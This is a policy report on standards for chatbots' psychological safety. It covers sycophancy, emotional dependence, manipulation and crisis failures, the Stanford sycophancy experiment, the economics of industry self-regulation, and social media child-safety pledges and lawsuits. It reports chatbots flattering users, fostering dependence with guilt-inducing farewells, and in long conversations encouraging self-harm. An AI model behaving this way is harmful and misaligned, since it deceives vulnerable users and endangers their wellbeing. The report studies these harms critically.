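# Industry-Led and Regulatory Standards for the Psychological Safety of AI Chatbots

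## What psychological safety means for chatbots, and who can set the rules

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. The best-known ones, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are general assistants. Others, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer users a character to befriend or romance. A chatbot is psychologically safe to the extent that it avoids harming its users' mental state, relationships and judgment. Management researchers also use "psychological safety" to describe teams whose members can admit mistakes without fear of punishment, but this report does not use the term in that sense.

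Public concern grew after two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, died by suicide following long exchanges with chatbots. Since then, companies have written their own rules and families have sued. By the end of July 2026, 16 US states had passed chatbot laws, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). People still disagree about whether companies, the state, or both together should set the standard.

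Four harms recur in these rules. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. At its worst, it feeds what JCOTS calls delusional spirals, in which a user believes a chatbot's fabrications and withdraws from people who would dispute them. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional support so heavily that it harms the user or displaces other people. Manipulation is design that steers users against their own interests into spending money, giving up private information or staying in a conversation they meant to leave. Crisis failure occurs when a chatbot misses signs of suicide or self-harm, or responds badly to them.

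Whether a chatbot has harmed a user depends on what the user's situation is compared with. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) uses two comparisons, life without the chatbot and life with a more responsibly designed one. The second sets a higher standard for the chatbot, because a lonely person may be better off with a flattering companion than with none, but still worse off than with one designed more responsibly.

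### How the harms arise

Sycophancy starts in training. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text in a very large body of writing, then adjust it with human feedback. People judge the model's answers, and training shifts it toward the kind they favor. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill on children and chatbots, traces sycophancy to this second stage. People like agreement, so an answer that sides with the user tends to score well whether or not it is right, and sycophancy can develop without anyone intending it. Knox and colleagues compare satisfying a user's momentary wish to giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit.

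A chatbot can also foster attachment by using "I", expressing simulated feelings and keeping a steady personality, which are social cues that people normally get from each other. If it stores details of a user's quarrels and fears, the next conversation continues a relationship instead of starting from nothing. JCOTS describes a six-month interview-based study in which people who came to a chatbot with a task often gradually became intimate with it, and some ended up dependent or isolated. Some products also make it hard to leave by using farewells that induce guilt. Because a company can alter or withdraw the product at any time, users sometimes grieve for a character that an update has changed.

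Long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards. A model bases each reply on the conversation so far, and after hundreds of similar messages, that history can outweigh the caution it learned in training. JCOTS cites an analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 users who reported severe psychological harm. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56.4% of replies and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. Because these users were selected for having been harmed, the figures don't show how often chatbots respond this way to ordinary users.

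Even a well-behaved model can have difficulty detecting suicide risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, points out that the best predictor of suicide is past behavior, and most chatbots have no access to that history. People also signal risk indirectly, such as by calling themselves a burden, and can move toward crisis and back within one conversation. Design still makes a difference. JCOTS reports a test on adolescent mental health emergencies in which general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80% of the time and companion chatbots did so 22.2% of the time.

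### How many people use chatbots for company or support

Survey results depend heavily on what each survey counts. The Pew Research Center, a polling organization, surveyed 5,119 adults for *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) and 1,458 teenagers for *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026). The research organization RAND surveyed 1,009 adolescents and young adults for *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media, a nonprofit concerned with children's media, asked 1,060 teenagers about "AI companions" for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) and surveyed 1,204 children for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026).

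| Survey | Respondents (US) | Use any chatbot | Use for company or support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | Adults, February 2026 | About half | 10% for emotional support or advice |
| McClain and colleagues | Ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | 64% | 16% for casual conversation; 12% for emotional support or advice |
| RAND | Ages 12–21, November 2025 | – | 19.2% for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed |
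| Robb and Mann | Ages 13–17, April–May 2025 | – | 72% have used an "AI companion"; 33% for social interaction or relationships; 12% for emotional or mental health support |
| Common Sense Media | Ages 9–17, March 2026 | 67% | 37% of those who use AI, to discuss feelings or personal problems |

The 72% figure stands out largely because of how Robb and Mann defined companions. They told respondents that companions were like digital friends, and that ChatGPT or Claude counted too if a teenager used it that way. Nearly half of the sample (46%) said they saw these companions as tools or programs. For emotional support alone, Robb and Mann reported 12%, the same figure as McClain and colleagues. RAND's higher figure comes from a sample that includes people up to age 21 and a question that covers ordinary stress. JCOTS states that 14% of adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support.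 It apparently added the 10% and 4% in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which would double-count anyone who does both.

Probably between one in eight and one in five young people turn to a chatbot for emotional support, and the share is rising. RAND's figure was 13.1% a year earlier. Of those who sought such advice, 63% had told nobody, and 92% found it at least somewhat helpful, though RAND's researchers warn that this may reflect flattery more than good guidance.

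People who use AI for emotional support mostly use general assistants. JCOTS cites British government research in which only 5% of them had used a product marketed for companionship. Laws on companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user across conversations, each define the category differently, and a definition based on marketing would miss most of this use.

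### The Stanford experiment on sycophancy

The most careful evidence on any of these harms concerns flattery. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a Stanford-led paper in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. Another language model graded the answers, and the endorsement rate covers only answers that clearly took a side.

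People endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time across 3,027 everyday requests for advice. The models did so in close to nine answers in ten on average, which is 48 or 49 percentage points higher (the paper gives both figures). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a range of 38 to 55 points above the human rate.

This is the source of the much-quoted finding that chatbots endorse users "49% more often" than people do. The figure is a gap in percentage points and applies to everyday advice. The California committee's staff applied it instead to deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior, and the paper's abstract can be read that way. Cheng and colleagues tested that kind of behavior with 6,560 statements, such as a plan to paste a former supervisor's signature onto some work. The models endorsed 47% of them, with no human rate for comparison. A third set contained 2,000 posts from a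 Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure is 0% only because the researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had already judged to be in the wrong.

They then tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale, and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants also rated the flattering answers 9 to 15% higher in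 quality and were 13% more likely to want to return. This supports the account of training given above, since developers train on this kind of approval.

A warm tone did not alter participants' judgments of the dispute any more than a neutral one. Whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or to an AI also made no difference. It is easy to legislate a requirement to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but on this evidence doing so does not protect them against flattery.

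The study's participants were English speakers in the United States with an average age of 38, so the results are weak evidence about teenagers. The researchers measured what people intended to do right after one exchange, not what they did weeks later. They compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Companies have also replaced many of the models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and propose that regulators require behavioral audits before release. Their data show that users reward flattery in the short run, but no experiment on users can establish whether a large company would give up that reward voluntarily.

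### What nobody has yet shown

Nobody has shown that chatbots have made users across a whole country lonelier, more dependent or more suicidal, as JCOTS concedes even though it favors legislation. Most studies are small or short, the products change faster than researchers can publish, and a person's troubles usually have several causes. Common Sense Media found that 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it rarely or never. The survey cannot show whether heavy use causes loneliness or lonely children seek out chatbots. Knox and colleagues describe the causal paths they draw from design features to harms as hypotheses for others to test.

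There is also some evidence of benefit. JCOTS describes a study of chatbots built for mental health treatment in which symptoms of depression and anxiety improved after two months, though the gain was negligible by the third.

JCOTS argues for acting despite the thin evidence, both because the worst cases are grave and because the evidence is thin partly as a result of companies not having to report incidents or submit to independent testing. The second reason seems stronger, because it justifies requiring disclosure even if the harms turn out to be rare. It gives less support to rules about what a chatbot may say, which can backfire. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that a chatbot that ends the conversation may abandon someone in the middle of a crisis.

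### Who writes the rules, who checks them and what follows a breach

Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that companies would develop and use it responsibly. However, other organizations could also set the rules.

The simplest rule is a company's own policy. The company writes it, checks its own compliance and decides whether to act on a breach. It can also change the policy quickly. Policies differ even on basics such as the minimum age, which Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) gives as 13 for OpenAI's users and 18 for Anthropic's.

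In an industry pledge, several companies agree on a text, often with charities or officials taking part. The signatories usually report on themselves, and a company that breaks the pledge risks embarrassment. As of early 2026, chatbot makers had no such pledge on suicide prevention. Saltz and Leibowicz describe laboratories working largely in isolation, with legal caution and competition limiting what they share. In March 2026, the Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people together at OpenAI's New York offices to look for common ground, but enforcement and liability were not initially on the agenda.

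Certification adds an outside certifier, which inspects companies against its own requirements or those of a standards body. A company that fails loses its seal. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, published a recommended practice on simulated empathy in 2026, but such a document binds nobody until a certifier tests against it or a law refers to it. Some laws also create a safe harbor, which treats a company as compliant if it follows an approved program.

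Under co-regulation, industry drafts a code, and a regulator can refuse it if it is not good enough. Once approved, the code has legal force, and the regulator can investigate and seek penalties.

When rules are set by statute, the legislature drafts them, with lobbying from all sides. Regulators or public prosecutors check compliance, and courts impose the penalties. For example, California's SB 1119, as amended on June 25, 2026, would have required yearly independent audits for the state's attorney general and allowed penalties of up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. It would also have let children who suffer actual harm, or their parents on their behalf, sue without waiting for a public official (a private right of action).

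Courts can hold a company liable even if no rule for chatbots existed beforehand. An injured user or a bereaved family sues, and a judge or jury decides whether the company was careless or its product defective. The plaintiffs investigate the company, using their power to demand internal documents, and the company pays damages if it loses. OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits by November 2025, according to JCOTS. Limited causal evidence causes the most difficulty in court, because a plaintiff has to prove that the specific chatbot contributed to the specific injury.

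Many of these rules, whoever writes them, treat minors differently from adults, so they depend on age assurance, which means any method of establishing a user's age range. The weakest method is self-declaration, in which users type in a birth date, because a child can lie. Robb and Mann criticize companion services that claim to be adults-only for relying on it. Age estimation infers a range from a person's behavior or appearance. It requires no identity documents, but it will lock out some adults and let some children through. Document verification is the most precise method, but it requires adults as well as children to prove who they are to a service that may also hold their most private conversations.

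## Why a leading company's rules can raise or lower protection

A large chatbot company can rewrite its policy and, within days, change what hundreds of millions of people encounter. Rivals may then copy the policy, making it a de facto standard, which companies follow because the leaders do, though no law requires it. Self-regulation means that companies write and enforce their own rules. Economists have long studied it, mostly in polluting industries, and disagree about whether it protects the public. Much depends on why the leader acts and on what happens to companies that only pretend to follow.

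### How a leader can help

A company usually knows more than a legislature about how its product fails. Its staff can study failures, change the model and test the result in the same week. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), a draft paper on the chemical industry, lists expertise and efficient rule-making as the main advantages of self-regulation over government rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, describes in a text on trade associations how antitrust enforcers came to accept that they had neither the resources nor the expertise to fine-tune every market.

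A leading company can also prove that a safeguard is feasible. Once one company estimates its users' ages at scale, its rivals can no longer tell lawmakers that it can't be done. Some laws require companies to match what the leaders in their industry have already achieved. Under the US Clean Air Act, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, chemical plants that emit hazardous air pollutants must install the technology already in use at the cleanest plants of their type. An advance at the leading plants can therefore become a requirement for the rest.

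Without such a law, the leader has to rely on rivals copying its safeguards. Copying should cost a small firm little, because the leader has already funded the design work and made the mistakes. Rivals have most reason to copy a safeguard that also saves them money. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon mentions that companies may do voluntary environmental work because pollution is a symptom of inefficient production, so reducing it also cuts costs. Chatbot makers may face the opposite incentive. Cheng and colleagues found that users prefer flattering answers, so a company that leaves its model sycophantic may win customers from one that corrects the problem.

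### Doing just enough to avoid a law

People who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies can exploit this by improving voluntarily until a campaign would gain too little to be worth the effort. These improvements can be real, since the paper found that companies cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups.

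A hypothetical calculation shows when this helps the public. Suppose a law would cost a company $100 million and has a 50% chance of passing, for an expected cost of $50 million. If a voluntary measure costing $20 million cut that chance to 10%, the company's expected cost would fall by $20 million to $30 million, made up of $20 million for the measure and $10 million for the remaining chance of the law.

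The voluntary measure may leave the company's users less protected. Suppose the law would prevent 100 serious harms a year and the measure would prevent 30. Without the measure, the law has a 50% chance of passing, so users can expect 50 prevented harms on average. With the measure, they can expect 37, because there is a 90% chance of preventing 30 and a 10% chance of preventing 100. If the law instead had a 30% chance of passing and the measure cut this to 5%, the company's expected cost would still fall, from $30 million to $25 million, but expected prevention would rise from 30 harms to 33.5.

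The same measure can therefore lower protection if a good law was likely to pass, and raise it otherwise. A voluntary measure also protects people during the years when a bill is still being debated, a benefit this calculation omits. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, makes the related point that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements because political opposition has ruled out anything stronger. Critics of a company's policy therefore need to say which law it displaced and how likely that law was to pass.

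### Rules that cost rivals more

A leading company may also want a law. Innes and Sam (2008) note that a company may cut pollution voluntarily either to discourage lobbying for tighter standards or to bring those standards about because they would hurt its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983) provide the theory behind the second motive in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, where they point out that a compulsory product standard can exclude rivals at almost no cost to a dominant firm. Unlike a price war, this strategy requires no period of losses, and it can be profitable even if every rival survives.

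Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they supply less and the market price rises. The dominant firm profits if, at its existing level of output, the price rises by more than its own average cost. In symbols, the condition is

ΔAC < ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − s) × η)]

Here ΔAC is the increase in the leader's average cost, and ΔMC is the increase in its rivals' cost of serving one more customer. The leader's market share is s, while ε and η measure how strongly customers' demand and rivals' supply respond to price. As an invented example, suppose the leader has 60% of the market, ε is 0.5 and η is 2. A rule that adds $1 to rivals' cost of serving one more customer then lets the leader charge about 62 cents more, and the leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than that.

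Many chatbots are free to use, so the price effect may matter less than the fixed cost of compliance, which is the same however many users a company has. Suppose age assurance and a crisis protocol (a procedure for detecting and answering signs of suicide or self-harm) cost $10 million to build. That is one cent per user for a company with a billion users and $10 per user for a company with a million. The smaller company may have to close, or may never start. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that earlier theory had concentrated on costs that vary with output.

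Real rules are usually less lopsided than this. A small company can buy individual age checks from a supplier, and a legislature can exempt small companies or give them more time. But exemptions carry their own risk, because small companies do not necessarily make safer chatbots. In the test of adolescent emergencies that JCOTS reported, companion chatbots did far worse than general assistants. If a rule drives out the most dangerous products, users may be safer even with fewer choices.

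A company's own policy applies only to that company, so the leader gains this advantage only if the rule becomes mandatory for everyone. When a leader supports a law, as OpenAI has done in California, it may want to protect users or to gain this advantage.

### Joining for cover and copying what exists

According to the policy researcher Jennifer Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and officials see as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. In those industries, a badge of good conduct is most valuable to the companies with the most to hide. If nobody checks, these companies can join, display the badge and change nothing, a problem economists call adverse selection. Membership can also lead honest companies to reduce their efforts, since the badge protects them either way.

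A company facing a lawsuit can argue that it was not negligent because it followed its industry's accepted practice. A weak common standard for chatbots could therefore make it harder for injured users to win in court, even if no legislature ever adopted it.

Regulators can make a weak standard hard to replace by writing it into law. Lawmakers who lack technical staff have good reason to start from what companies already do, since they know it works and the industry won't fight it. But the result depends on which companies they copy. The Clean Air Act rule is modeled on the best performers, so the others have to improve. A law that copies ordinary practice gives companies a reason to stop there, and replacing it takes another campaign.

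### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

The best-studied test of these arguments is Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's trade association adopted in the late 1980s. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together included more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. Members assessed themselves, and the association expelled none of them for noncompliance in the program's first decade.

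King and Lenox (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000) compared members of a self-regulation program with non-members, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They took emissions from a federal register, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong, as were companies that polluted more than their peers. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members.

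That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, largely because few companies joined or left the program during the period. Their study is good evidence that the program did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so members could truthfully advertise large reductions even though companies outside the program did at least as well.

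Because dirtier companies tended to join, members might have polluted even more without the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by predicting membership from facts that should not affect the plant under study. For example, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might push Dow into the program without changing anything at a Dow plant in Louisiana. Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while pollution from all plants was falling by 4% a year. In the earlier draft, they estimated that air pollution, adjusted for plant size, increased by 7–9% in some versions of the analysis and found no average reduction in the others. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither the paper nor the draft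 supports the claim that the program cut pollution.

For accidents, by contrast, Li and colleagues cite research in which members had significantly fewer than non-members between 1988 and 2001, though their own analysis of 1995 to 2010 found no such advantage. They suggest that safety rules may be in every plant's own interest. An explosion destroys the company's property and injures its workers, whereas much of the damage from emissions falls on other people. If the same reasoning holds for chatbots, voluntary rules should do more to prevent suicide, which brings lawsuits and headlines, than to reduce flattery or emotional dependence, which keep users coming back.

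### What outside certification changed

The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, which answered the most obvious criticism of the program but seems to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, compared the change in emissions at members' plants with the change elsewhere, and found no discernible average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method on 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

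The most likely reason is that auditors had no emissions limit to check companies against. As Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft, certification instead required a company to have a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals. Government rules also expanded from covering 13% of the program's original activities in 1988 to 75% by 2002, which left certifiers less to add. Certification has worked better elsewhere. In two careful studies described in the same draft, plants certified under ISO 14001, an international environmental standard, cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

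King was more hopeful about the reforms. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he credits the industry with introducing inspections and a system for disciplining members, and cites research finding that members had become more likely to run systems that reduce toxic waste. The later studies, with data up to 2010, do not show similar progress on emissions or accidents.

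Expelling members may matter more than inspecting them. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) describes work with Nash on four trade association programs and more than 4,000 firms. Polluters tended to join at least one program, while cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members, although four programs are too few to prove that expulsion was the cause. The nuclear industry's safety body had a stronger sanction. According to King and Lenox, it twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

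### Why video game ratings worked better

American video game companies set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) in 1994, after senators held hearings on violent games and threatened legislation. The board gives each game an age rating, including M for players aged 17 and over. No federal law requires shops to follow these ratings. The FTC tested whether they did by sending in teenagers aged 13 to 16 without their parents. In the survey it published in 2000, 85% of the teenagers bought an M-rated game. The figure fell to 69% in 2003, 42% in 2006, 20% in 2008 and 13% in 2011.

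Publicity from the FTC can't be the whole explanation, because the agency tested music in the same way. In 2000, 85% of the teenagers also bought albums with an explicit-lyrics warning, and in 2011 64% still could. Record companies decide for themselves which albums carry the warning, whereas games have a separate rating board that can fine publishers. Console makers also don't license unrated games, and most large retailers won't stock them. A chemical company lost nothing by ignoring Responsible Care, but a publisher that left the game rating system would lose most of its market.

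It also helped that the rule cost shops little and was easy to check. A shop that turns away a 15-year-old loses one sale, and may get it back when a parent comes in. An inspector only has to see whether the sale went through. By contrast, judging whether a chatbot answered a distressed teenager well takes expertise, and a company that discourages heavy use loses some of its most active customers. However, the FTC's surveys measured sales in shops, not what children played at home.

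The ratings also helped the industry defeat a California law that banned the sale of violent games to minors. The US Supreme Court struck it down in 2011, partly because it found that the voluntary system already did much to keep minors from buying such games. Shops kept enforcing the ratings after the ruling, and in the FTC's next survey, published in 2013, the figure was again 13%. A voluntary standard can therefore forestall legislation and still protect people, provided it was already effective before the law was struck down.

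### Signs of leadership and of entrenchment

Outsiders can observe a company's conduct more easily than its motives, which may be mixed. The following signs help to distinguish useful leadership from entrenchment, in which a weak standard has become hard to replace.

| What to look at | Suggests useful leadership | Suggests entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| The company's conduct once the threat of a law recedes | It keeps or tightens the rule | It delays, weakens or stops enforcing the rule |
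| The law it supports | The law would require changes to its own product | The law describes what it already does, or blocks stricter rules |
| Evidence of success | Outsiders test what happens to users | The company lists its features and policies |
| Breaches | Companies lose money, customers or membership | Nothing happens |
| Smaller rivals | They can use the leader's methods cheaply, or reach the same result in another way | They must buy or build the leader's particular system |
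| Better safeguards appear | The standard rises to include them | Officials treat existing practice as sufficient |

Some of these signs are stronger evidence than others. Almost any rule with a fixed cost burdens small companies more, whether or not the leader wanted that, so a small rival's complaint is weak evidence by itself. A leader's support for a law is stronger evidence if the law would leave its product unchanged while outside tests show that the product still fails users.

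## Social networks' voluntary child-safety pledges

Social networks are the nearest precedent for chatbots. Both depend on keeping young people's attention, and the companies that own them know far more about the harms than parents or officials do. Apart from a federal privacy law for children under 13, the United States for many years relied largely on social networks' own promises to protect young users, which they often made when they faced the prospect of a lawsuit or a bill.

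### MySpace's agreement with the states

In January 2008, MySpace, then the largest social network in the United States, issued a joint statement with the attorneys general of 49 states and the District of Columbia. The officials were mainly worried about adults who used the site to find children. MySpace promised to make the profiles of 16- and 17-year-olds private by default, to respond to complaints about inappropriate content within 72 hours, and to let parents submit a child's email address so that nobody could open an account with it. Texas refused to sign because the agreement didn't require MySpace to verify users' ages.

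On age verification, MySpace promised only to organize a task force. Harvard's Berkman Center led the group, which included the companies themselves. It reported to the attorneys general during 2008 and concluded that no single technology would keep children safe. It also found that children were more likely to be bullied by other children than approached by adult predators. Several attorneys general disputed this finding.

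The agreement did not appoint an outsider to check whether MySpace kept its promises, and it set no penalty for breaking them. The states still had their ordinary legal powers. It took a subpoena for MySpace to disclose, in February 2009, that it had removed about 90,000 registered sex offenders. The company had evidently found many of them with a tool it had built.

Facebook signed a similar agreement in May 2008 and soon overtook MySpace. Instagram, which Facebook bought in 2012, did not make new accounts private by default for users under 16 until July 2021, a few weeks before Britain's Children's Code took full effect. It extended the default to new users aged 16 and 17 in 2024. MySpace had shown that private defaults were feasible while it led the market, but Facebook took another 16 years to match them on Instagram.

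### Europe's principles and the tests of them

The European Commission encouraged a similar pledge a year later, but it also paid outsiders to check the results. In February 2009, 17 companies, including Facebook, MySpace, Google and Microsoft, signed the Safer Social Networking Principles for the EU, and others joined later. The seven principles covered safety information, services suited to users' ages, tools such as blocking, ways to report abuse, responses to reports, privacy, and the review of prohibited content. One recommended measure was to show a minor's full profile only to approved contacts by default. The principles had no legal force. Each company decided which recommendations suited its service, then published a declaration of what it was doing.

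The Commission published the first assessment, by Elisabeth Staksrud and Bojana Lobe, in February 2010. It covered 25 services from 20 companies. Staksrud and Lobe compared the companies' declarations with the principles, and testers then opened accounts as children to see what the services did. The testers checked what strangers could see and sent in reports asking for help. Only 40% of the companies showed minors' profiles just to friends by default, and about a third replied to the reports.

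The Commission credited most companies with making it easier to change privacy settings, block other users and delete unwanted comments. The largest gap between what companies declared and what they did was in work that had to continue after a tool was built. For example, a company could truthfully declare that it had a reporting button even if nobody answered the reports.

Verónica Donoso led a second round of tests in 2011. Of the first 14 services, only Bebo and MySpace restricted minors' profiles to approved contacts by default, even though this was one of the clearest recommendations in the principles launched two years earlier. The share was lower than in the first round, but the two rounds covered different sets of services, so the difference doesn't prove that companies' compliance had worsened.

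Unlike the chemical industry's auditors, Europe's testers had a clear standard, at least for default privacy, and could show that companies did not meet it. The Commission could publish the results and express disappointment, but the principles gave it no power to fine anyone.

### Instagram's Teen Accounts

Meta introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram in September 2024, nine months after New Mexico sued it over child safety. Instagram automatically put teenagers into these private accounts, which restricted messages from strangers, filtered sensitive content, reminded users to leave after an hour and silenced notifications overnight. Users under 16 needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

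A year later, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) with academic researchers at Cybersecurity for Democracy and several child-safety groups. They identified 53 safety tools that Instagram had announced for teenagers, some of them older than Teen Accounts, and tested 47 using accounts that posed as teenagers and adults. They rated 30 (64%) as ineffective or no longer available. Another nine reduced harm but had limitations, and eight worked as Meta described. In one test, Instagram delivered a message telling the recipient to kill themselves and did not warn the sender.

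Meta replied that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them. It said teenagers in the accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Both sides could be right, because the testers examined whether each tool could fail and did not track ordinary teenagers over time. Several of the groups involved campaign against Meta, and a count of tools treats minor and major settings equally. Even so, a parent relying on Meta's list would have expected far more than eight of the 47 tools to work fully.

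### What the courts added

New Mexico's case against Meta shows how a company's voluntary safety claims can acquire legal force. The state sued under its consumer protection law, which let a jury decide whether Meta had misrepresented its platforms or omitted their risks. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid explains that, to set the penalty, the jury had to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would not have used them if they had been. In March 2026, the jury found 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, for a total of $375 million.

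The trial also produced internal documents that no pledge had required Meta to publish. Witnesses described a 2018 internal report that called features such as autoplay and endless scroll "addictive-like". According to a company presentation from August 2022, 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Meta did publish regular reports on how much content broke its rules, but an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that these measured what Meta could detect, not what teenagers experienced. Biedscheid found that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young users.

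In the second phase, Biedscheid decided without a jury that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance, which New Mexico law defines as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Meta had compared the case to that of a polluting factory, whose owner must stop the emissions but need not close the plant. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated psychological harm and sexual exploitation as the pollution.

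The New Mexico judge's August 6 order requires Meta to pay $567 million. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million will go to treatment for young people. The order also limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and requires warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that these measures cover only New Mexico and have no deadline, and that Meta has said it will appeal.

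In March, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, had negligently designed products that contributed to the teenage mental health problems of a young woman who had sued them. Damages totaled $6 million, and TikTok and Snap settled just before the trial (Claims Journal, 2026). Meta's share was $4.2 million, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026). A single award of this size is negligible for either company, but this was the first trial among hundreds of similar claims. More than 1,400 school districts have also sued social media companies, according to JCOTS.

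### A settlement that depends on rivals

State attorneys general began a joint trial against Meta in Oakland, California, on August 18, 2026, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) counts 51 attorneys general in the main agreement, representing 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, Florida is still litigating, and New Mexico had its own judgments. Meta (2026) announced a cost of about $18 billion over ten years, which apparently includes the Texas settlement. The California Attorney General said the main settlement needed court approval, and China Daily's *Meta to pay $18b to settle states' teen safety lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal judge has approved it.

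By default, Meta must now mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes and prompt teenagers after every 15 minutes of continuous use. Teenagers or their parents can also choose a feed that isn't personalized and turn off autoplay, but neither setting is the default. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits. Within a year, Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart to a set level of accuracy.

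The limits on use, and almost a third of the money, depend on what Meta's competitors do.

| Term | From the start | If rivals accept equivalent terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit, which teenagers need a parent's permission to turn off | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined | One hour on each app |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of both limits | Five years | Ten years |
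| Payment to the states | About $12.7 billion | About $5.3 billion more |

The stricter daily limit would halve the time allowed to a teenager who uses only Instagram, but would not affect one who already splits two hours equally between the two apps.

Meta names YouTube and TikTok as the rivals that would each have to adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age assurance, and make a matching payment. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) also includes Snap, and says the condition on teen protections could be met through a settlement or similar commitment, a state or federal law, or verified voluntary compliance. A new competitor could undo the arrangement if it attracted at least five million teenagers who spent 30 minutes a day on it for four consecutive months.

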